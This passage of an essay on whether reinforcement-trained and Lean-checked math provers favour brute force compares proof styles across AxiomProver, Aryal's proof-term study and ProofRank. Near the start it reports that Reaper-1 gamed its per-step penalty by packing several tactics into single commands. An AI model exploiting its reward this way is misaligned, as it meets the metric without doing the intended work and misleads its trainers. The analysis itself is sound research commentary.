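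This is probably because the training objective depends on the number of steps as well as on whether the proof passes. As in AlphaProof, every step carries a penalty of 1, however much it contains. The model learns to predict the remaining penalty, and its predictions steer the search toward proofs with few steps. Packing five tactics into one command reduces the penalty by four without removing any work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model increasingly exploited this. Between stages 4 and 5, the number of commands that Lean had to check fell by two-thirds, but total checking time fell by only a quarter.

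Partway through stage 5, Wang and colleagues also began keeping at most two successful proofs of each theorem, choosing those with the lowest estimated cost. This selection directly favored short proofs, so the final figures don't reflect ordinary reinforcement learning alone. But it can't have started the packing, because it began with the fourteenth batch of stage 5, and the median command had already grown from 29 to 79 characters over the first ten. The problems differed from batch to batch, but that probably doesn't explain such large growth.

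Wang and colleagues also found that steps introducing an intermediate claim or definition rose from 15.9% of all steps after stage 4 to 35.3% after stage 5. They interpret this as a sign that the model was organizing its proofs around useful lemmas, which would count against the worry that training suppresses insight.

But the percentage rose largely because the proofs had fewer steps. Multiplying it by the mean number of steps gives about 1.8 such steps per proof at both stages. The command `have`, which states an intermediate claim, also appears inside longer steps, and counting those uses gives a modest increase, from about 1.8 to 2.2 per proof. The use of automation was almost constant, with about 2.5 calls to the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` and 1.5 to `simp` in a typical proof at both stages. Stage 5 therefore changed how tactics were grouped into steps much more than it changed which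 tactics the proofs used.

The earlier change, between imitation training and stage 4, fits the worry about brute force better. Automation tactics rose from 25.5% to 32.9% of the commands that began a step, and case analysis and induction together rose from 2.1% to 7.3%. The share of problems that the model proved in a single step rose from 23.2% to 49.0%. The model had apparently learned to call a solver or split into cases sooner. But its proofs also got shorter, so the number of steps that began with automation fell from 5.5 per proof to about 3.7.

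A one-step proof may suit an easy problem, or it may hide a long computation. In a problem from the 1984 AIME, f(n) is n − 3 when n is at least 1,000 and f(f(n + 5)) when n is smaller, and the task is to find f(84). A person can work out a few values just below 1,000 and notice that f is 997 at even numbers and 998 at odd ones. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) presents a prover that solved the problem with one call to `simp`, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had needed more than 2,000 lines. This does show skill with tactics, as the paper says, but `simp` most likely just applies the definition repeatedly, so the shorter proof makes no more use of the even-odd pattern than the longer one.

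Wang and colleagues also print two complete proofs of one theorem, from stages 4 and 5. The theorem says that the sum of the cubes of the numbers below n equals the square of their sum. The usual argument is by induction. Let S be the sum of the numbers below n. Including n adds n³ to the sum of cubes, and it changes the square from S² to (S + n)², an increase of 2Sn + n². Since S = n(n − 1)/2, that increase is

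n²(n − 1) + n² = n³,

so the two sides stay equal.

The stage 4 proof uses the formula for S, but surrounds it with dozens of rounds of simplification, several case splits and a second induction. The stage 5 proof is less than a third as long and much easier to follow. It applies the induction hypothesis, expands the square, substitutes the formula for S and leaves most of the algebra to automation. It also treats even and odd numbers separately, which has nothing to do with why the theorem is true. Division on Lean's natural numbers rounds down, so the proof must show that dividing by 2 leaves no remainder. Stating the formula as 2S = n(n − 1) would have avoided this.

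In this example, both the argument and its presentation improved, but not because the prover used more intermediate claims. The stage 4 proof contains two `have` statements, both restating facts the prover already had, and the stage 5 proof contains none. Counting `have` statements is therefore an unreliable way to look for insight. We also can't tell how typical the improvement was from one pair of proofs chosen by the developers.

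### Finer feedback and time limits

Kim and Yun offer another pair of proofs, from a prover before and after training with their tactic-level rewards. The problem, adapted from the 1960 olympiad, includes showing that x < 45/8 whenever

4x²/(1 − √(1 + 2x))² < 2x + 9.

Before training, the prover cleared the fraction and called `nlinarith` without hints, and the proof failed. After training, it assumed x ≥ 45/8, stated as an intermediate claim that the left side would then be at least 2x + 9, and gave `nlinarith` a fact about the square root to help prove it. The later proof is better organized, but neither attempt uses the simplification that makes the problem easy. The left side equals (1 + √(1 + 2x))², so the inequality reduces to √(1 + 2x) < 7/2, which gives x < 45/8. Kim and Yun describe their examples as anecdotal.

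Kim and Yun also trained the prover with Lean limited to 5, 10, 15 or 30 seconds to check each proof. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer and earned no reward. The 15-second limit worked best overall, and both 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. They suggest that a moderate limit discards overcomplicated proofs and so teaches the model to write shorter, more standard ones.

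That hypothesis is plausible, but they didn't test it by classifying the arguments or counting automation tactics. A time limit can exclude a long conceptual proof with many small steps, but also a three-line proof in which `nlinarith` has to multiply a long list of hints. Which kind it discourages more depends on the problems and on how fast Lean runs on the developers' computers.

Reaper-1's searches allowed 10 seconds per command, long enough to pack a lot of work into one command. Even after stage 5, the median command took under 0.05 seconds. But the share taking more than a second had risen from 1.85% to 9.73%, so a much tighter limit would have begun to discourage the heavier commands that the per-step penalty favored.

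## What machine-written Lean proofs look like

In December 2025 the company Axiom entered its automated prover, AxiomProver, in the Putnam competition. It solved all twelve problems in Lean, eight during the exam and four over the following days. Axiom's published proofs total nearly 12,000 lines. With proofs this long, it helps to consider the argument separately from how the prover wrote it out.

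The main description of the arguments is a commentary that Axiom published about its own product in January 2026. It covers eight of the twelve problems, and Axiom presumably picked the more striking ones.

### A picture and 1,061 lines

Problem B4 is about an n-by-n grid of nonnegative integers. Every entry above the diagonal from bottom left to top right is zero. With each move one square to the right or down, the number either stays the same or grows by 1. Here is an example with n = 4:

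```
0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 1 2 2
0 1 2 3
```

The task is to prove that S ≤ (n + 2)N/3, where S is the sum of the entries and N is the number of nonzero entries. In the example, S is 13, N is 8 and the bound is 16.

One of Axiom's mathematicians found a solution that fits in a single picture. It matches each position on the diagonal with its own 1, so the grid contains at least n ones. In the example, the two 1s on the diagonal match themselves, the zero at the bottom left matches the 1 to its right, and the zero at the top right matches the 1 below it.

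This count is also the key step in MAA's *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026), the official solutions from the Mathematical Association of America, and a short induction does the rest. If the diagonal is all zeros, the first row and column contain only zeros, and deleting them leaves a smaller grid with the same S and N. Otherwise, subtract 1 from every nonzero entry and then delete the first row and column. The result is again a smaller grid of the same kind. Its sum is S − N, and it has N − r nonzero entries, where r is the number of ones in the original. If the bound holds for the smaller grid, then

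S ≤ N + (n + 1)(N − r)/3.

Since r is at least n and N is at most n(n + 1)/2, the right side is at most (n + 2)N/3.

AxiomProver's proof is 1,061 lines long and uses 1,433 tactics. Axiom calls it "a tedious bookkeeping argument" about rows and columns, with four large lemmas and a completely different structure from the human proof. It apparently took relatively few tokens to find, since the published figures list 249,000 for B4 and at least 2 million for every other problem.

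Of the eight proofs in the commentary, this one best fits the worry about brute force. Axiom also says that formalizing the picture would have been painful, and that difficulty may be why the prover didn't use it. But we can't tell from the finished proof whether the prover tried the matching and gave up or never found it.

Facts about rows and columns don't by themselves indicate brute force, either. The official solution finds its 1s by following rows and columns until the numbers rise to 1, and a Lean version would have to spell out all of those steps. MAA also prints a second human proof, which is longer and has to treat patterns that run into the edge of the grid separately.

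### A good idea, clumsily written

Axiom files its account of problem A6 under "Victory of Brute Force". A sequence starts at 0, and each number b is followed by 2b² + b + 1, which gives 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776 and so on. Calling these b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, the problem is to show that for every k ≥ 1 the difference

b(2ᵏ⁺¹) − 2b(2ᵏ)

is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by 2²ᵏ⁺³, where b(m) means the m-th number. For k = 1, it is 2776 − 2 × 4 = 2768 = 16 × 173, which is divisible by 2⁴ but not by 2⁵.

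Checking cases can't settle this, because there are infinitely many values of k. One way to prove it is to let F(x) be the result of applying the rule 2ᵏ times to a starting number x. If c = b(2ᵏ), then F(0) = c and F(c) = b(2ᵏ⁺¹). Expanding F in powers of x, with m for its slope at zero, gives

F(c) − 2c = (m − 1)c + (terms in c², c³ and so on).

Both c and m − 1 are divisible by 2ᵏ⁺¹ but by no higher power of 2, so the highest power of 2 that divides their product is 2²ᵏ⁺². The remaining terms all have even coefficients, so they add only multiples of 2²ᵏ⁺³. For example, when k = 1, c is 4, m is 5, and (m − 1)c is 16.

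One of Axiom's mathematicians recognized that the problem called for power series of this general kind but couldn't finish it. AxiomProver finished it in just over four hours. According to Axiom, AxiomProver's proof differentiates the relevant power series in a "wonderfully clunky way that no human would ever write".

The proof uses a derivative to keep track of powers of 2. This identifies a feature of the sequence that explains the result, and the method works for other sequences too, so the argument isn't brute force even though the differentiation is clumsy. At 588 lines, the proof is also the fourth-shortest of the twelve.

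The official solutions use induction and remainders rather than power series, although one of them implicitly contains the slope m as a product of factors 4b + 1. Such arguments are usually convenient to write in Lean. If AxiomProver just chose whatever was easiest to formalize, one of those inductions would seem a more natural choice than the proof it found.

### An idea the humans missed

Problem A4 asks for the smallest k for which 2,025 k-by-k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its two neighbors and with none of the others. (Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same product.) The answer is 3. Two-by-two matrices are too small because any two that commute with the same third matrix also commute with each other, unless the third is a multiple of the identity. The circle can't contain a multiple of the identity, because it would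 commute with every other matrix.

For k = 3, Axiom's mathematicians had separate constructions for up to ten matrices but no general method. AxiomProver made each matrix a projection onto a line in three-dimensional space. Two such projections commute only when the lines are perpendicular or identical. The problem then becomes arranging 2,025 directions in a ring so that each is perpendicular only to its two neighbors, which is much easier to think about.

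This argument is insightful, and the MAA's first solution uses the same projections. But AxiomProver's version is 960 lines long, and most of those lines check that the ring of directions exists. Axiom says a human mathematician would skip this part as intuitive.

The official solution has a small gap at this point, which shows why the checking is useful. It chooses the directions one by one, making each perpendicular to the one before and neither parallel nor perpendicular to any earlier one. The last direction must be perpendicular to both the first and the second-to-last. If the second-to-last lies in the plane of the first two, which the rules permit, the last direction is perpendicular to that plane. It is therefore also perpendicular to the second direction, so two matrices that shouldn't commute do. Ruling out finitely many more directions fixes the problem, but Lean would have rejected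 the argument until someone did so.

### Familiar ideas at great length

In problem B1, every point of the plane is red or green. Whenever three points of one color lie on a circle, the circle's center has that color too. The task is to prove that all points have the same color. A proof can start from the fact that a circle centered at a red point has at most two green points on it.

Axiom describes AxiomProver's solution as genuinely geometric. It uses two circles that each pass through the other's center, and Axiom's mathematicians had to draw the figure before they could follow the proof. One of MAA's solutions starts from the same two circles, with a red center R and a green center G:

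1. The circle around R already contains the green point G, so the two points where the circles cross can't both be green. For the same reason they can't both be red.
2. One crossing point is therefore red and the other green. Apart from these and the two centers, every point on each circle has the color of that circle's center.
3. Draw a third circle around one of the crossing points, passing through the midpoint of R and G. It meets the first circle in two red points and the second in two green points.
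4. The midpoint must have the same color as the center of this third circle, because otherwise the circle would have three points of the wrong color.
5. The same reasoning applies to the other crossing point. But the crossing points have different colors, and the midpoint can't match both.

MAA writes this proof in coordinates. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Zhao (2026) suspected that AxiomProver had also switched to analytic geometry. That would be compatible with Axiom's description, since a proof can be based on an idea about circles and still use coordinates for routine facts, such as that two circles meet in exactly two points.

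The longest of the twelve proofs, at 2,054 lines, is for A5. In any ordering of the numbers from 1 to n, each step from one number to the next goes up or down. The problem is to find which pattern of ups and downs has the most orderings, and the answer is the alternating patterns. When n is 3, for example, up-down has two orderings (1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1) and up-up has only one.

AxiomProver and Axiom's mathematicians both cut each ordering at its largest or smallest number. The pieces on either side don't affect each other, so one can count them separately and use induction. Away from the ends, the largest number can only stand at a peak and the smallest only at a valley. In an alternating pattern, every inner position is a peak or a valley, so each can hold one or the other. On paper, the argument takes a couple of paragraphs. AxiomProver took 518 minutes to prove the result in Lean, where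 it had to handle every special case at the ends.

### The same theorem in 103 lines or 1,089

Other systems have solved many of the same problems, so one can hold the theorem fixed and compare how much Lean they wrote. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, did this for four systems after removing comments and blank lines. These are the counts for six of the problems discussed by Axiom:

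| Problem | Aristotle | Numina-Lean-Agent | Seed-Prover 1.5 | AxiomProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 103 | 422 | 927 | 1,089 |
| A4 | 291 | 605 | 1,095 | 825 |
| A5 | not solved | 3,263 | not solved | 1,878 |
| A6 | 123 | 835 | 881 | 468 |
| B1 | 223 | 328 | 849 | 1,179 |
| B4 | not solved | 648 | 628 | 993 |

Problem A3 is a game in which two players take turns changing one digit of a string of 0s, 1s and 2s by 1, and neither may repeat an earlier string. The second player wins by always switching the first nonzero digit between 1 and 2. AxiomProver's proof is more than ten times as long as the one by Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. Since such a simple solution exists, different mathematical ideas probably don't explain most of the difference in length.

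Liu and colleagues point out that step-by-step provers like Aristotle tend to write very short proofs. Line count therefore partly depends on how a system groups its tactics, as step count did for Reaper-1.

### What Lean's kernel sees

Reading proofs one at a time is impractical at the rate machines now produce them. In a project described in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and around 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

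In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library, with about 36,000 theorems, and measured the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks. Aryal compared these terms with those from mathlib and two human research formalizations, and also measured three smaller collections of machine-written proofs, including AxiomProver's Putnam solutions.

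Much of the study concerns what logicians call cuts. A cut is an intermediate claim that a proof establishes and then uses. In Lean, people usually write one with `have`:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) : 0 < x * y + 1 := by
  have h : 0 < x * y := mul_pos hx hy
  exact add_pos h one_pos
```

The claim `h` is that xy is positive. Eliminating the cut means putting the proof of `h` directly where `h` is used, which gives the cut-free proof `add_pos (mul_pos hx hy) one_pos`. In this case it is slightly smaller than the original, because the original used `h` only once and naming it took extra space.

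A claim that a proof uses several times can save space. Suppose its own proof has 50 nodes, which are the individual pieces of a proof term. Writing it out three times takes 150 nodes. Proving it once and referring to it by name takes 54, by Aryal's way of counting. In general, a claim with a proof of size p that is used u times saves space when

(u − 1)p > u + 1.

A claim used only once can never satisfy this condition, though it may still make a proof easier to read. In mathlib, 74% of cuts are used only once.

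Logicians have long known that every cut, or use of a lemma, can be eliminated from a proof, but the resulting proof can be vastly longer. The philosopher George Boolos described an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. Real libraries are far less extreme. Even perfect sharing of repeated pieces would halve the size of only about 2% of mathlib's proofs.

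### More claims, less reuse

Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Much of this difference comes from how many proofs contain such claims. In OpenAI's library 47% of proofs have at least one, compared with 17% in mathlib. Among those proofs, the claims enlarge about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of mathlib's.

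The other main measure is how much of the available compression a proof achieves. Let S be the size of the cut-free form, A the size when one keeps only the author's claims that save space, and G the size when one names every repeated piece worth naming. The author has saved log₂(S/A) out of an available log₂(S/G). For example, if S is 400, A is 200 and G is 100, the author has cut the proof to half its size when it could have been cut to a quarter, which counts as 50%. For a whole library, Aryal divides the total saved across all proofs by the total available.

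| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | AxiomProver (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 73% |
| Proofs that their claims make larger | 13% | 26% | 40% | 67% |
| Available compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% | 30% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | – |

The savings are small in both cases, despite the gap between 31% and 73%. Aryal's averages imply that the useful claims in OpenAI's proofs shrink them by about 2.4%, when a reduction of at least 7.7% was possible. In mathlib, the corresponding figures are 2.0% and 2.7%. OpenAI's proofs therefore save slightly more than mathlib's, but they achieve a smaller share of the possible savings because they contain much more repetition.

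This kind of repetition is only loosely related to insight. The measure counts two pieces as the same only if they are identical, but a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that covers different cases. If a proof applies one elegant lemma to ten different numbers, the measure doesn't count the reuse.

Another of Aryal's collections shows how little the score depends on the underlying idea. It comes from Gauss, an AI system that completed a formalization of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. The original mathematics is famous for its ingenuity, and Maryna Viazovska received a Fields Medal largely for the 8-dimensional case. Yet the Lean version achieves only 14% of the available compression, the lowest share in the study.

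Some human-reviewed proofs also do badly. Mathlib has a proof by computation that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8-by-8 table of numbers, has determinant 1. The proof's cut-free form has 561,653 nodes, and the author's layout does not reduce that number. Naming repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052.

### How much of the difference is automation

Automation tactics complicate all these comparisons. When a proof calls `omega`, the tactic writes a certificate, a detailed proof that its answer is right, into the proof term. Certificates are often long and repetitive, and the author can't name any part of one. OpenAI's proofs call automation in 21% of cases and mathlib's in 4%. This difference is relevant to the worry about brute force, but it also means that measurements of proof terms partly measure the tactics rather than whoever called them.

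Aryal therefore repeated the measurements on proofs that call no automation. The gap in compression narrows from 42 percentage points to 31, with OpenAI at 55% and mathlib at 86%. The total compression available among the author's own claims no longer differs clearly between the two. The surplus of intermediate claims does not change.

Aryal compares proof length by how often a randomly chosen OpenAI project has more steps per theorem than a randomly chosen mathlib project. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 87% for all proofs and 73% for those without automation. Aryal concludes that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they call more automation, but automation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since 73% is still well above 50%.

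A separate test compares the kinds of steps in proofs, ignoring names and most mathematical content. By this measure, OpenAI's library is 5.8 times as far from mathlib as random samples of mathlib are from the rest of it. The most distinctive pattern is a call to `omega` in the middle of a chain of equations. The ratio falls to 3.7 when Aryal collapses each certificate into a single step. Some of the remaining difference may reflect subject matter, since this test doesn't compare projects within the same area of mathematics.

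Even the choice of tactic can look like a difference in reasoning. Mathlib recently replaced `omega` with a newer tactic, `lia`, that does the same job, while OpenAI's library still uses `omega`. Aryal counts the two as one tactic in the main results. Counting them separately increases the measured distance from mathlib by about 13%, even though the arguments are the same.

Mathlib is also an unusually demanding standard. Reviewers shorten its proofs before accepting them, and its lemmas are meant for other people to reuse. The human research projects are a fairer comparison in some ways, because their authors were trying to prove a particular result, as OpenAI's model was. They share several of the traits that separate OpenAI's library from mathlib:

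| Median over projects | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Hypotheses never used | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Intermediate claims never used | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |

By these figures, people doing research write proofs as long as OpenAI's and leave as many hypotheses unused. The machine-written proofs clearly differ only in their number of intermediate claims. Without automation, the human projects also reuse repeated pieces about as well as mathlib does, while OpenAI's do not. But the human sample is just 11 compiled projects from two efforts, so their authors' habits could easily influence the result.

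### Whether the reward produced this style

AxiomProver probably learned from proof-checked rewards. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, the notes to a 2026 interview with Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, describes Lean's checks as useful in both training and problem-solving. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale*, a second-hand account that seems to summarize the same interview, reports that Axiom trains existing models further on mathematics and Lean, then applies reinforcement learning with the results of Lean's checks as the reward. It also lists training models to write elegant proofs among the unsolved problems.

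The reward may therefore have caused the bookkeeping in B4, but the same prover, presumably with the same training, also found the projections in A4. Isolating the reward's effect would require proofs from an otherwise similar system trained without it.

Numina-Lean-Agent combines Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5, with tools for using Lean and other models that draft proofs in prose. Liu and colleagues did no training of their own. Over all twelve Putnam problems, Numina-Lean-Agent wrote 10,598 lines of Lean and AxiomProver wrote 10,266. Training specifically for Lean proofs is evidently not necessary to write proofs this long. But the comparison is heavily confounded, because Claude's own training may have included some Lean and the two systems had different tools and budgets.

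The habit of stating many small claims also has a plausible explanation other than the reward. A system that checks its work with Lean as it goes can locate a mistake more easily if each step is a separate claim. When Liu and colleagues used their agent to formalize a research paper, it sometimes divided the argument into smaller lemmas than the plan called for, which they took to be an adaptation to the demands of formal verification. Reinforcement learning might strengthen this habit even if it didn't create it.

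Aryal's study can't separate these explanations, because it compares finished libraries whose creators differed in much more than training. Fresh competition problems would allow a better test. In Zhao's forum thread, Joseph Myers proposed having several AI systems make many independent attempts at each problem. One could then count how often each system uses each known approach and compare that with the range of solutions human contestants find. Doing the same count for one prover before and after training it on whether Lean accepts its proofs would show whether approaches like the picture for B4 become rarer.

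## Whether models writing ordinary prose avoid brute force

If Lean's proof checking pushes models toward brute force, models that write proofs in ordinary prose should use brute force less. General-purpose models now solve enough competition problems in prose to allow a rough comparison.

### Which models calculate more

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProofRank, a benchmark that compares natural-language proofs on qualities other than correctness. Its 382 problems cover algebra, geometry, combinatorics, number theory and calculus, and 241 of them are reworded from olympiads and similar contests. Every problem has a known final answer, which makes wrong solutions easier to catch, but models must still write a full proof.

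Petrov and colleagues compare two models on a problem only if both solved it. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, first checks each final answer and looks for missing steps. It then compares the proofs that pass in pairs and picks the one from each pair with greater "computational ease", meaning less brute-force algebra, enumeration, case-checking or other heavy calculation. This criterion covers only part of what makes a proof brute-force.

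One problem asks how many rooks fit on a 2,025-by-2,025 board if no rook may attack four others. Every rook must then be the first or last rook in its row or column. The model Step-3.5-Flash matched each rook away from the edge of the board with a different empty square on the edge. If a rook is leftmost in its row, for example, the square at the left end of that row is empty, and no other rook is leftmost in that row. So the board holds at most 8,096 rooks, the number of edge squares, and filling the edge reaches that number. Gemini 3 Flash instead counted at most two end rooks in each row and two in each column, then subtracted the ones it had counted twice.

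Two human annotators judged Gemini's proof more computational and the other proof more insightful, but hardly anyone would call Gemini's proof brute force. A low rating for computational ease means only that a model calculates more than the other models in the comparison, which included no human proofs.

Petrov and colleagues turn the results into ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about 73% of comparisons. They also reran most of the models with a prompt that asked for lighter computation. These are the results for seven of them:

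| Model | Problems solved | Computational ease | Rating change with the lighter prompt | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1609 | +444 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1566 | +319 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1636 | +239 | −10.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 852 | +426 | −7.1 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 829 | +411 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 988 | +188 | −13.4 |
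| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1414 | +103 | +2.9 |

The three most accurate models are also the three least computation-heavy, so solving hard problems evidently doesn't require heavy calculation. Among the other models, accuracy is a poor guide to how computation-heavy the proofs are. Gemini 3.7 Flash solves almost as many problems as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the ratings imply that DeepSeek's proof would be judged less computation-heavy in about 88% of their comparisons. Across all 13 main models, the rank correlation between accuracy and computational ease is about 0.25. Petrov and colleagues report correlations with accuracy between 0.2 and 0.4 for every quality except the ability to follow a requested technique, which depends on correctness by design.

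Among the ten less accurate models, the relationship reverses, and the weaker ones tend to calculate less. Qwen3.5 is the clearest case. Petrov and colleagues found that it often pursues elegant ideas and avoids the brute-force geometry common among the other models. It also fails on more than 70% of the problems. Failed attempts don't count toward its rating, so it can look good even if many of its elegant ideas don't work.

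The prompt for lighter computation raised the median model's rating by 250 points, enough to beat its own usual proofs about 65% of the time. Accuracy fell by a median of 2.3 percentage points. Much of the calculation in these proofs is therefore a default style, not the only way the models can solve the problems. GPT-5.4 could drop some of it without losing accuracy, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13.4 percentage points, which suggests that its accuracy had depended on the calculation. The prompt left the order of the models mostly unchanged.

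### How far to trust the judge

These findings depend on a language model judging which proof is more computational. To check its judgments, three of the researchers and an outside annotator with olympiad experience compared pairs of proofs, making 112 judgments on each quality. Counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement, the annotators agreed with one another 84.8% of the time on computational ease. The model agreed with the researchers 82.1% of the time, so it did nearly as well as another person would have. An earlier version, which scored each proof separately from 0 to 10, reached only 66.7%.

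The outside annotator saw only 22 pairs, so this is a weak check on the researchers' shared tastes. GPT-OSS-120B is also one of the ranked models, although it comes only eighth of 13 for computational ease. Its filter for correct proofs made 13 mistakes in a sample of 200, and in ten of them it accepted a proof with a missing step.

The annotators agreed about as often on which proof was more insightful (85.1%), but ProofRank doesn't rate models on insight, and computational ease is an imperfect substitute for it. In one problem, someone rolls a die six times. After each roll, they put the next of six stickers, numbered 1 to 6, on the face that came up, covering any sticker already there. The task is to find the probability that exactly one face is blank, given that all the even-numbered stickers are still visible.

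Qwen3.5's solution uses the fact that one blank face means exactly two rolls landed on the same face. Of the 15 pairs of rolls, six would cover an even sticker, which leaves nine. GPT-5.4's solution is a longer count that repeatedly adds and subtracts overlapping cases. Both annotators called it more computational, but also more elegant and more insightful. One could well disagree about the insight, since Qwen3.5's count isolates the fact that matters, but the annotators clearly did not treat calculation and insight as opposites.

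### Coordinates in geometry

Petrov and colleagues also collected human solutions, mostly from official sources and the forum Art of Problem Solving. They had a language model group the human and machine solutions to each problem by method. On average, 24% of correct machine solutions matched no human method, and 31% of human solutions matched no machine method. In geometry, the unmatched machine solutions often used complex numbers, trigonometry or Cartesian coordinates, and 47.3% of GPT-5.4's solutions matched no collected human method.

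That figure doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.4's geometry is brute force. Petrov and colleagues stress that the human collection is incomplete, and the result also depends on how finely the model distinguishes methods. GPT-5.4 has one of the best ratings for computational ease, so its unusual methods can't all be laborious. In number theory, where the models often relied on obscure techniques from the literature, Gemini 3 Flash had a similar rate of unmatched solutions (45.0%).

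Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine solutions more directly in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took 4,895 competition problems, each with one human and one machine solution, and had a language model extract the main strategies, which they sorted into 30 types. The human solutions made more use of symmetry, extra points and lines, and angle chasing (working out one angle after another until the result appears), while the machine solutions made more use of algebra and coordinates. The gap was widest in geometry and much smaller in algebra and number theory, where people also work mainly with symbols.

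Neither study establishes how often human contestants use coordinates, and there seem to be no published counts from contest scripts. Contestants do use them, and their slang for solving geometry this way is "bashing". The human solutions collected for ProofRank also include algebraic approaches to many geometry problems. Published solutions tend to be the ones somebody thought worth showing, whereas a contestant with 20 minutes left may well prefer a reliable calculation. The gap between people and models could therefore be smaller than these collections suggest.

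Models use coordinates selectively. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of machine-written proofs graded by human judges, reports that models often defaulted to coordinates or complex numbers on easier olympiad geometry, where the algebra stays manageable. On harder problems they tended to switch to traditional geometric arguments and often made mistakes, such as confusing the orientation of angles, putting points in the wrong order, or treating unequal angles as equal. Axiom describes its Lean prover's solution to Putnam problem B1 as genuinely geometric, so writing in Lean doesn't force a prover to use coordinates.

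### Euclid from the ground up

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked models to reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that derives geometry and number theory from a short list of assumptions. The models could not use coordinates. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

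For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite. The list contained Euclid's definitions, his postulates (mostly assumptions about geometry), his common notions (general rules, for example, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other) and the earlier propositions. The model had to record every item it used. Li and colleagues compared these records with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

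About 40% of Opus's citations and 47.5% of GPT-6 Astra's are to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in the human text. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

They also measured how similar two proofs' citations are by dividing the number of items both cite by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Runs of Opus have an average similarity of 0.68 to one another but only 0.37 to the human proofs. Some of that gap is expected, because runs of the same model should resemble one another more than they resemble Euclid's proofs. Different models were also generally closer to one another than to the human text, which is better evidence of a shared style. But with only one human text, it's impossible to say whether two mathematicians' proofs would have been any closer.

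The 40% figure can also mislead, because Opus cites earlier propositions more often than the human text does. It makes about 3,575 citations per run, nearly twice the human text's 1,889, which implies about 2,100 citations of earlier propositions, compared with about 1,600 in the human text. The propositions it picks tend to come from further back in the book. Most of its additional citations are to basic facts that Euclid leaves unstated, as one might expect from a model that has to list everything it uses.

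A separate model classified each proof by its main steps, and human experts checked some of its work. About 68% of Opus's proofs used the same steps as the human proof and differed only in the level of detail in their citations. About 27% took a different route. On average, nearly half of the extra citations in those proofs were to results that the human proof ultimately depends on.

Citations show what a proof relies on, not how much it calculates or how many cases it checks, so they don't measure brute force. A proof can cite one advanced theorem and then check a thousand cases, and a proof that starts from definitions can be short and illuminating.

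Proposition 5.18, for example, states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves this by contradiction, using three earlier propositions. The machine-written proof that Li and colleagues describe cites none of them and works from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. By that definition, a : b equals c : d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is, respectively, greater than, equal to or less than nd.

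A direct proof along these lines takes little work. Subtracting mb from both m(a + b) and nb reduces their comparison to that of ma with (n − m)b. Likewise, subtracting md from both m(c + d) and nd reduces their comparison to that of mc with (n − m)d. If n is greater than m, these two comparisons agree because the original ratios are equal. Otherwise the left side is greater in both. Philosophers who distrust proofs by contradiction would probably prefer this argument to Euclid's.

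Instructions also affect the two habits differently. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations barely changed. By contrast, most models in ProofRank calculated noticeably less when told to. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast is another reason not to count the Euclid results as evidence of brute force.

Citing basic facts at every step may still make proofs tedious to read. It also resembles the surplus of intermediate claims that Aryal found in OpenAI's Lean proofs. If the two have a common cause, Lean is probably not the whole cause, because Li and colleagues' models wrote in prose.

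### Explanations other than Lean

Rewarding correct final answers could favor brute force in the same way as rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. In the selection model, a method spreads if it passes the check more often, whatever does the checking. When the answer is a number, coordinates or a search through small cases can produce the right one without any insight into why it is right. The *Echo Chamber* experiments used final-answer rewards without Lean, and training amplified the most accurate solution format.

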